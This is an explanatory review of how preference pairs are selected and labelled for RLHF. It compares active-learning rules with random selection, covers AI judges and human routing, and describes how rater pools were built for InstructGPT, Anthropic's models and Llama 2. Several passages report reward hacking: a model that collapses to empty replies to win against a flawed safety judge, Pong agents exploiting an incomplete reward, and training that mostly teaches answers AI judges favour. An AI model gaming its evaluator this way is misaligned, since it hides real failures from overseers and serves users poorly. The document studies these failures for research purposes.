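*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) uses the same weights to train classifiers. A model that predicts the winner of a preference pair is one such classifier. Items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm calculates q for each from the item and the labels so far. It requests a label with probability q and, if it gets one, divides the item's training loss by q. In the main version, q is the largest difference in loss on that item between any two models that still fit the past labels well. If all those models make the same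 prediction, q is zero and the algorithm requests no label. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) adapts the idea to a pool of items available from the start, which is closer to the situation of a developer with logged prompts.

Correcting with inverse-probability weights matters when a reward model is too simple to fit all the raters' choices. Suppose it has a single weight for warmth, but raters like warmth in replies to anxious users and dislike it in legal answers. The weight it learns then depends on the mix of prompts. If a selection rule picks mostly legal questions, the reward model will favour cold answers for everyone. With the correction, the fit reflects the mix in the original pool. The theorems about uncertainty rules avoid this problem by assuming that the reward model has all the right features. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the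 best model of the chosen type even if no model of that type fits perfectly.

The main drawback is variance. In the example above, one more error among the 95 lower-stakes outputs would raise the estimated error rate from 6.0% to 7.0%. The simplest guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove requires q to stay above some minimum, and in the worst case the number of labels grows with one divided by the square of that minimum. At a minimum of 0.1, the method could need up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary training under this bound. For their own rule for choosing q, they prove that the method never needs many more labels than ordinary training.

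Rater disagreement limits how many labels any such method can save. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, every active learning method needs labels for a share of items roughly proportional to the lowest achievable error. Raters disagree about model outputs often enough that even the best predictor of their choices would make many errors, so the method would need labels for a substantial share of the pairs.

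Weighting also can't recover information about outputs that had no chance of being selected. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because the algorithm selects items at random with known probabilities. A developer who sends only the 300 top-ranked pairs to raters gives every other pair zero probability of selection. Adding a small random sample, as OpenAI did, gives every item some chance.

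The weights that correct the bias also remove the extra emphasis on serious cases. Only 10 of the 60 estimated errors are high-stakes, but if each of those does 100 units of harm and each of the others does 1, they account for 1,000 of the 1,050 units. A developer can restore the emphasis by multiplying each output's weight by the harm an error on it would cause, so that training minimises expected harm instead of the number of mistakes.

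### Sending the difficult cases to people

AI judges are cheap enough to label nearly everything, so a developer can spend its budget for human labels on the items where the AI judge is unreliable. This approach is called routing. In the value formula, the last factor becomes the chance that a person would correct the AI judge's label. The difficulty is finding the likely errors without paying someone to check every label.

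In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistent answers. The model in training answers each maths or physics question eight times. They form a preference pair from a response with the most common final answer, which is preferred, and one with the least common, which is rejected. If the most common answer appears at least four times out of eight (five for physics), the pair counts as high-consistency.

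In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs to an "oracle", a labeller whose answers it treats as correct. Half are the low-consistency pairs with the least agreement. The other half are high-consistency pairs, because a model can make the same mistake eight times. To find those mistakes, CoAct selects questions whose internal features in the model are far from those of questions with verified answers. In the fourth round on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 83% of the pairs selected this way had the wrong preferred answer, compared with 70% when selecting the least consistent of the high-consistency pairs. CoAct also trains on the remaining high-consistency pairs, using the model's own labels, and on new questions that the model writes.

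After four rounds of CoAct, the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model, rose from 23.5% to 43.6% on GSM8K. The best competing selection rule reached 39.4% and random selection 34.6%. CoAct reached only 36.4% when it trained the model on the oracle's labels alone, so its lead came from the extra data that the model labelled for itself, not from choosing better pairs for the oracle. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on the oracle's labels alone gave 12.0%, about the same as random selection.

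The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, so the experiment had no human raters who could disagree. The consistency measure also requires final answers that a program can compare. Eight replies to the panicking user might all give good advice without sharing a final answer.

Xu and colleagues also offer a formula for the worth of AI labels. If each label has a random chance e of being wrong, N of them are worth N(1 − 2e)² oracle labels, which have no such errors. With e = 0.2, 700 AI labels would be worth 252 oracle labels. However, their proof shows only that this is an upper limit. At the same error rate, for a pair on which a rater would choose the better answer 90% of the time, each AI label is worth about 0.17 of an oracle label, not 0.36. The formula also assumes that errors are random, but AI judges have consistent biases.

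*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group at Microsoft, works on answers that a program can't check. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels every pair, and the method trains a reward model on those labels. It then looks for labels that the reward model contradicts even after training on them, since these conflict with the general pattern and are often wrong. It automatically reverses the labels with the strongest conflict and sends the next group to human raters. The next reward model trains on the more trustworthy pairs, with each human label repeated four times.

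On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train a language model on each version of the Anthropic data, and an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the starting model. The model trained on the RLTHF data won 58.1% of the time. The model trained on the same number of randomly chosen human labels, with AI labels for the rest, won 52.5% of the time, and the model trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%.

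The researchers changed some of the human labels used in these tests. They trained a reward model on the original human choices, then reversed the 25% of Anthropic labels and 20% of summary labels that disagreed with its predictions. This was meant to remove mistakes, but the method can't distinguish mistakes from minority tastes. The reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already made more uniform. Training on the original human labels gave a win rate of 51.0%.

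Selecting the right pairs also did very little without two further steps, repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs. In a test that started from the weaker labels of GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy on the Anthropic data after five rounds. Without those two steps, accuracy fell to 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels at all. The random baseline, as described in the paper, simply mixes human labels with AI ones, so RLTHF's lead over it can't be credited to its selection rule alone.

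Human labels can also guide the AI judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people verify a small "gold" set of pairs and tested a reward model on it. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large pool. For pairs that it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, down to one at 90%. AI judges, given similar gold examples in their prompts, labelled the retrieved pairs. The final training set held 26 million of the 40 million pairs they collected.

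In a one-round test, filtering by AI judges without gold examples improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Gold examples added another 0.9 points, while human checking improved the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. But people needed time and tools to do better than the AI judges. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, within the 0.6-point variation between the sets of pairs in that comparison. Notes on what a good answer required raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol, with web searches for factual claims and tests for code, raised it to 3.2. A developer who sends difficult pairs to hurried raters may therefore gain very little.

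Liu and colleagues used no new human labels in the second, larger stage. They trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs and used it to filter other pairs. A pair passed only if its existing label matched this gold model's prediction and also agreed with either the AI judges or the best earlier reward model. About five million pairs passed, so the preferences of the people who checked the gold set helped select millions of pairs they never saw.

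All three methods estimate how likely an AI label is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would do. Suppose an AI judge mislabels 2% of answers about medicines and 40% of limericks. These methods would send the limericks to people. But if a medicine error has a harm score of 500 and a limerick error has a score of 1, the expected harm per label is 10 for medicines and 0.4 for limericks, so people should label the medicine answers first.

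A developer also needs to check some of the labels that seem reliable, since an AI judge can be consistently and confidently wrong. If the judge labels 100,000 pairs on its own and people check a random 1,000 of them, each checked pair represents 100. Finding 30 errors would suggest an error rate of about 3%, or 3,000 pairs, with a margin of about one percentage point. The developer can check a larger share of the questions about medicines and give each of those checks a smaller weight in the estimate.

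## Experiments that compare selection rules

To test a selection rule, researchers train one model on the pairs the rule chooses and another on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Random selection is a stronger baseline than it may seem because it takes almost no computation, draws from the whole pool and doesn't depend on an uncertainty estimate that may be wrong.

The source of the labels limits what each experiment can show. Researchers can ask people to label pairs as the rule selects them. This is closest to what a developer does, but it is expensive because each rule needs its own labels. Researchers can also replay a dataset that people labelled earlier, hiding each label until the rule selects that pair. The labels still come from people, but the rule can only select from pairs already collected. Most recent experiments use an AI judge or an existing reward model instead of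 raters. The model in training can then write new answers throughout the experiment, but a single judge doesn't reproduce the disagreement within a rater pool.

### Clips of games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents' behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. To decide which pairs to show, the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. It then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

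Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs. For this test, a program supplied synthetic labels, always preferring the clip with the higher true score. Each robot task used 700 labels and five runs, and each Atari game used about 5,500 labels and three runs. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it helped on around three-quarters of the tasks. In the main experiments, people labeled clips live, but the rule had chosen all of those clips, so those runs have no random control.

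The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. As an agent changes, it behaves in ways that the early labels didn't cover. Random selection avoids this problem if it samples from the agent's current behaviour.

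Later work on simulated robots suggests that the advantage of a selection rule depends on how many labels the reward model already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) studied learning from recorded behaviour. Starting with 50 random labels, a running robot scored 41.6 when further pairs were chosen by ensemble disagreement and 34.2 when they were chosen at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial labels. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

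*LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on feedback from simulated teachers with conflicting preferences, compared random selection with an entropy rule that chose from ten times as many candidates. The entropy rule gave a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues also found longer clips more useful per comparison, though less useful per frame. A developer who pays raters per comparison might therefore gain more from redesigning the comparisons than from choosing which ones to show.

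### Replayed human labels

Gleave and Irving tested whether the same idea works for language, using a dataset of people's comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters and could request up to 4,096 labels from a training set of 92,858 comparisons. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label of the one that a selection rule ranked highest. One rule chose the comparison predicted to be closest to a tie. Another chose the comparison on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. A third, based on Thompson sampling, picked one member of the ensemble at random and used its predictions to rank the comparisons.

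None of the rules significantly beat random selection over five runs. The near-tie rule may have failed because many near ties came from disagreement between raters. Selecting by variance between ensemble members should have avoided that problem, so Gleave and Irving checked whether that variance measured model uncertainty at all.

The researchers trained another model on the full human dataset and used it to generate artificial labels. They then knew the true probability behind each label and could compare an ensemble's actual error on each pair with the spread of its predictions. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Even the best ensemble's spread therefore accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

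The reward models were nonetheless well calibrated overall. Summaries they gave a 70% chance of winning won roughly 70% of the time. But their predictions did not reliably show whether a probability near 50% came from a lack of data or from a real split among raters. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. Giving each member a new random final layer and its own sample of the labels may not have made them different enough.

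The task also left little room for improvement. Even with the whole training set, the 417-million-parameter model matched only about 62% of human choices on the test set, where guessing would match 50%. Any advantage from a rule that selects 4,096 labels has to fall within that range of about 12 percentage points.

Melo and colleagues later obtained a much better result using existing human comparisons of summaries. Their selection rule, BAL-PM, combines an ensemble's uncertainty with a term for prompt variety. It needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection on two datasets. Selecting by uncertainty alone tended to produce redundant pairs. An ensemble's uncertainty can therefore be useful even if it is imprecise, provided that something else prevents this redundancy.

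Shen and colleagues also reported that their D-optimal rule outperformed other selection methods and was more stable across several open language models and datasets. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts improved label efficiency further. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters, so the results show how quickly one reward model can learn another's preferences.

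Replays may understate how well a rule could work in practice. Gleave and Irving note that newly written summaries might make more informative pairs than those in the dataset. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) likewise distinguishes tests on existing datasets from real use, where the language model generates new answers. A replay can also overstate a rule's benefit if the dataset contains many duplicates or careless labels. The rule can beat random selection by avoiding them, but a developer with cleaner data would see a smaller gain.

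### Choosing from thirty models' answers

The largest recorded gains come from Melikidze and colleagues, whose rules chose from an unusually varied set of answers. Thirty open models from 12 families answered each prompt, and each rule chose two of the 30 answers for labelling. An AI judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the answer with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. All the rules used the same prompts, so the experiment tests only the choice of answers.

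The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each set of pairs, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model. Scores run from 0 to 1. The language model's score averages four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks better answers higher.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
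|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain outcome) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two strong answers) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (two strong answers) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (wide gap) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (wide gap) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

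Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, rules that look for a wide gap in quality clearly beat random selection for both models. InfoMax, which considers only uncertainty, did worse than random selection for the language model. It beat random selection by 0.019 for the reward model, just short of the 0.02 threshold.

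The rules that compare two strong answers did badly on both measures, even though they did find strong answers. A pair therefore needs a clearly worse losing answer as well as a good winning one. This makes sense for DPO, because it trains the model to avoid the losing answer even when that answer is excellent.

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the wide-gap rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection did much better than it had with DPO, but only on large datasets. The wide-gap rules still reached their best results with far fewer labels.

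About two-thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's. Most of the rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. DeltaUCB led by only 0.016 on school maths problems and did no better than random selection on a test of following precise instructions. The method seems to have taught the model mainly to write the kinds of answers that AI judges prefer.

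The last row of the table makes it hardest to credit the uncertainty estimates. This method always marks the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It uses no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the language model the largest gain. It failed as a source of data for reward models, where its gain was about a third of random selection's, and it also did poorly with IPO and SimPO. For DPO, though, a reliable difference in quality between the two answers apparently mattered more than information about anyone's preferences.

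Melikidze and colleagues' main comparison omits a rule that picks the widest estimated gap and ignores uncertainty, so it can't show how much DeltaUCB's confidence bounds contribute. Using fewer labels also doesn't necessarily reduce the total resources needed, because the method requires running 30 models on every prompt.

### Choosing from one model's answers

Developers more often collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) designed a rule for this situation in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The rule keeps the prompts with high answer entropy, then selects the answer pairs with the largest gap between the rewards DPO assigns to the two answers.

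The rule from Muldrew and colleagues selects prompts on which the model is uncertain, but pairs on which it is certain. They call the reward gap a measure of the model's certainty and choose the pairs where it is largest, which is the opposite of choosing near ties. Later papers often treat the whole rule as uncertainty-based, including *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and the paper by Melikidze and colleagues.

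Their reason is that a confident mistake produces a large correction. As in reward-model training, the push on the reward gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the winner. If the model gives one answer a 90% chance of winning, the push is 0.9 when that answer loses but only 0.1 when it wins. With e as the chance that the model's prediction is wrong, the average push is

0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.8e

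A tie always gives a push of 0.5. The confident prediction therefore gives a larger average push only if e is above one half, meaning the model is wrong more often than right. The same threshold applies at any level of confidence. Muldrew and colleagues argue that the model is often wrong early in training, but this argument alone justifies the rule only if the model is wrong on more than half of the selected pairs. Pairs with a wide gap may have other advantages, such as answers that differ more in content.

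Muldrew and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters to continue film reviews and summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. The active methods raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average. The researchers chose GPT-4 partly for its consistency. When they had it judge the same 50 pairs twice, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. They considered human raters impractical because the study needed repeated runs with different datasets, models and rules.

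Oh and colleagues tested the same kind of rule on newer models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote new answers throughout training, and the team chose which pairs to label either by the rule or at random. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers ran each combination three times and measured how often the trained model beat its starting version.

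Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection, and in some tests it was clearly worse. When GPT-5 judged the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting version. The model trained with active selection won 49.0%, which was no improvement. When GPT-5-mini judged how harmless three smaller models were, random selection gave the higher average win rate for all three. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B, at 85.1% against 66.4%.

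Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training compared with 9. This matters less if people supply the labels. Assuming the processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents, which is less than a single human comparison, so saving one label per cycle would cover it. The stronger objection is that Oh and colleagues found that active selection didn't save any labels.

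### Collapses during training

Active selection did sometimes prevent a more serious failure, in which a model learns to score well with a flawed judge in ways that ruin its answers. In one run with Gemma-2B and a reward model designed for safety, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the model's win rate had risen above 70%, presumably because an empty reply is harmless.

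Oh and colleagues checked for such collapses by measuring the models' accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. In the harmlessness test with that reward model, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and almost nothing under active selection. With the weakest judge, it lost 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. The results under random selection varied so much between runs that one or two collapses probably account for most of the average loss.

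This protection didn't extend to every setting. On prompts that asked for general help, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection with the weakest judge but gained 1.1 under random selection. The reported spread is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 31 points and the other two gaining slightly. With a stronger reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than nine points on average, whether selection was active or random. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such collapses happen.

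The formula for the average push could explain why active selection might lower both win rates and the risk of collapse. If the model gives one answer a 90% chance and is wrong 20% of the time, the average push is 0.26, about half the push for a tie. Training on pairs whose outcome the model mostly predicts correctly would therefore change it less, so it would learn less from each label but also be slower to exploit the judge's flaws. If this is the explanation, a developer could get similar protection more cheaply by lowering the learning rate.

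In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods for continuous training improved a model for a while but then suddenly made it worse. They avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so that each update slightly favours the answers the model has just written. This worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model, and it didn't involve choosing different pairs.

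### Why the results differ

Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both tested rules that favour pairs of answers with a wide estimated gap in quality, and got opposite results. A likely reason is how much the answers varied. A set of 30 models, the smallest with under a billion parameters, produces many pairs in which one answer is much better. Two answers from the same model are usually closer in quality, so an unusually wide estimated gap between them is more likely to be an error.

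Suppose the true gaps between answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, while the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the expected true gap is

estimated gap × 2² / (2² + 1²)

An estimated gap of 3 then corresponds to a true gap of 2.4 on average, at which the better answer wins about 92% of the time. If the answers come from one model and their true gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same estimate corresponds to an average true gap of 0.6, at which the better answer wins about 65% of the time. The same rule would therefore select clear contrasts from the first pool but mostly noise from the second.

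The two experiments also estimated the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on the accumulating labels, while Oh and colleagues used the reward from DPO. Before training begins, the model is identical to its starting version, so every answer has a DPO reward of zero and the rule can't rank any pairs. The rule's early choices therefore depend on very small changes in the model.

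Oh and colleagues used their rule to choose prompts as well as pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts fixed. Favouring prompts with high answer entropy may have left out many ordinary requests that random selection would have covered. Oh and colleagues did not test the two choices separately, so either could have caused the poor results.

Which pairs are best to label also depends on what the labels will train. A reward model has to score every kind of answer, including mediocre and strange ones, so it benefits from varied training pairs. That may be why random pairs worked almost as well as the most uncertain ones for training reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' test, and why pairs from just two Qwen models worked badly. A language model trained with DPO needs clear examples of what to write and what to avoid. It learns little from pairs of nearly equal answers, and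 a noisy judge will often label the worse answer as the better one.

A developer who trains a separate reward model can meet these needs with different pairs. In the system that Asghari and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A simulated rater compares two of them, and the reward model learns from the result, then scores all 16. The language model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as well as the labelled pair. The pairs with the widest predicted gaps need no additional labels, so the developer can reserve labels for comparisons that improve the reward model.

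With this approach, a 9-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects the combined effect of several changes. In Asghari and colleagues' version of ordinary RLHF, all the labelled answers came from the starting model. Their new system updated both models after every 64 comparisons, used the stabilising constant and chose answers by the reward model's uncertainty. Isolating the effect of that last change would require comparing the full system with an otherwise similar one that sends the rater two random answers out of the 16. They also extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, though they had only 200,000 training prompts.

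### Fewer ties for human evaluators

Evidence from human raters supports one part of the case for wide gaps, which is that people find it easier to choose between answers that differ more. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied human evaluation, in which people compare two finished models to find out which is better. A tie uses up a judgement but gives little information about which model should rank higher, so the researchers ranked prompts by how much the two models' answers differed, using the probabilities each model gave to the words in its own answer.

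Up to ten people took part in each comparison of two models, and they agreed about 70% of the time. The researchers collected all the judgements first and then reordered them. For two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, the top fifth of the ranking contained 54.6% fewer ties than a random fifth. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4%.

Boubdir and colleagues found much smaller benefits when the models came from different families. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the same ranking method produced 1.4% more ties than random selection, and an alternative measure produced 9.9% fewer ties. People can usually tell unrelated models apart, so there are fewer ties to avoid. The method helps most when a developer compares two similar versions of one model.

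Boubdir and colleagues also found that the top 20% to 30% of their ranking was enough to identify the same winner as the full set of judgements. This is less significant for Dolly, whose two versions had ratings of 1,403 and 1,397 on the full set. Those ratings imply that the better version would win 50.8% of the time. A method that confidently separates two nearly equal models may be misleading.

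Leaving out ties also exaggerates the difference between models. Suppose one model wins on 24 of 100 prompts, the other wins on 16, and the remaining 60 are ties. The first model wins 24% of all comparisons but 60% of those with a winner. An evaluator who selects only prompts with clear winners would need to weight the results, or add a random sample, to find out how often users would notice a difference.

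### Live raters and larger models

None of these experiments compared a selection rule with random selection while people labeled a language model's answers live during preference training. Christiano and colleagues used live raters for short video clips, but tested random selection only with synthetic labels. The replays used real human choices, but about text that already existed. In the experiments where a language model wrote new answers as it learned, the preference labels came from reward models or AI judges. The closest test with people was Markov and colleagues' work on OpenAI's content filter, but its labels recorded categories of harmful content, not preferences between answers.

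The models trained in these experiments were also small compared with current frontier systems. The largest had about 9 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues consider it an open question whether their result would hold at 70 billion or more. Larger models may already have learned so much about what people like that the choice of labels matters even less. But they may also produce so few bad answers that random selection rarely yields a useful contrast. AI companies may have tested this internally without publishing the results.

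Using human raters instead of AI judges could change the results in either direction. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality might help more with people than with AI judges, because tired or hurried people make fewer mistakes when one answer is obviously better. But if nearly everyone would choose the same answer, a human label adds little to what an AI judge could provide for less than a cent. The human labels worth paying for may be those that differ from the AI judge's, and an experiment that treats the AI judge's labels as correct can't identify them.

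A proper test would be expensive because the two methods can share few labels. Once training begins, the models write different answers, which raters have to judge separately. Three runs for each of two methods, with 10,000 labels per run, would take 60,000 human comparisons. At a dollar or more each, these would cost at least $60,000, not counting the evaluation of the finished models. That evaluation also needs many comparisons. With 1,000 independent human judgements, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which could hide much of the 1% to 6% gain that Muldrew and colleagues reported.

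## What developers have disclosed about their labelling and their raters

Developers' records describe live raters at work, whereas most of the experiments on language models did not use any. But the records rarely include a control group, so they seldom show what difference a developer's choices made. The most detailed accounts of the raters themselves date from 2022.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

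Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor, to write example answers for InstructGPT and rank its outputs. They took most of the prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. They removed prompts with long shared openings, filtered out personal information and used at most about 200 prompts from each customer. They describe no selection rule based on model uncertainty. Customers wrote 80% of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the rest.

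For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, mostly from models trained only on the example answers. Four answers give six preference pairs and nine give 36, so the full set contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent.

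To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Splitting the prompts evenly would have given each contractor about 830, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report the actual split.

OpenAI screened candidate raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. It looked for about 75% agreement with its labels when candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and a score of 6 out of 7 for their replies to sensitive prompts. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The cutoffs were flexible and the final choice was subjective. In a voluntary survey of 19 contractors, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

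Contractors also followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. They prioritized helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges on simple questions partly because of an instruction to reward humility, though someone who saw only the finished model might have blamed the raters' own caution.

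Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general. They add that customers influenced the model through their prompts, and that most of those customers came from an OpenAI waitlist that began with the company's own employees. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

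### The held-out rater test

OpenAI hired a second group of raters, who supplied no training labels, to test whether InstructGPT had merely learned its contractors' preferences. These raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did.

The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups, and tested them on labels from the fifth. The reward models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. If one or two raters' quirks had dominated the data, accuracy should have dropped more.

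Neither test can detect a preference that both groups share. Suppose 80% of the contractors available through Upwork and Scale AI prefer warm answers, but only half of the model's users do. A model that learned to be warm would please the held-out raters as much as the training raters and still fail to suit many users. The main known difference between the two groups was the screening, so comparing them reveals little about the effects of hiring through those vendors.

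GPT-3 was also easy to beat. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, one of its answers was that pumpkins are strong magnets. Even raters with very different tastes would presumably reject such answers. In the main comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 percentage points). If held-out raters had reversed all their choices on the 5% of prompts where taste mattered most, that rate would have fallen only to 81.5%. If each group's rate had a similar margin of error, the researchers could easily have missed the difference.

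The unscreened held-out raters agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, more than the 72.6% Ouyang and colleagues report for the screened raters. Screening therefore didn't obviously make the pool more uniform, although the two groups may have judged different comparisons. A stronger test would recruit held-out raters from the model's users and show them pairs of good answers that differ in style.

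### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The researchers assessed these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not screen anyone for agreement.

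The project came to rely on about 30 "select" workers for its high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a week, so their preferences counted most. They supplied more partly because Mechanical Turk paid by the task, while Upwork paid by the hour.

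These crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers. Each held a conversation with the model, saw two replies at every turn and continued with the one they chose. A prolific worker who liked to discuss personal troubles could therefore supply much of the data on that subject. The two replies came from the same model or from two different ones. In the last phase, the researchers updated the models roughly every week. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, excluding those where the worker expressed the weakest possible preference.

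Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers had largely let the workers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a variety of opinions would make up for lighter checking. The guidance they did give suggested showing empathy to a user with a difficult personal situation and being concise when the user wanted something practical. They also told workers never to reward false statements, yet workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

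Anthropic's research on harmful answers used a larger pool of raters, but the work was similarly concentrated among a few of them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 US crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, or about 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else.

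The researchers did not define "harmful", so the data strongly reflected those 50 people's ideas of harm. Three reviewers who rated how successful 1,000 of the attempts had been did not always agree with the original workers. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers repeated their main analysis with a correction for prolific workers and got similar results. But that analysis compared how easily people could provoke different models, so it didn't test whether a model trained without data from the 50 busiest workers would have learned a different idea of harm. The researchers also couldn't connect workers' backgrounds to their choices, because the demographic survey was anonymous.

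### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, an open model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Meta used each batch to improve the reward model and the chat model, then collected new comparisons of the latest chat model's answers so that the reward model stayed accurate on them. Raters followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained a reward model for each.

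Raters also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model predicted the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when they called the preferred answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Meta's researchers attributed such drops to raters' subjectivity and the subtle differences between similar answers. They considered accuracy on clearly different answers most important for improving the chat model.

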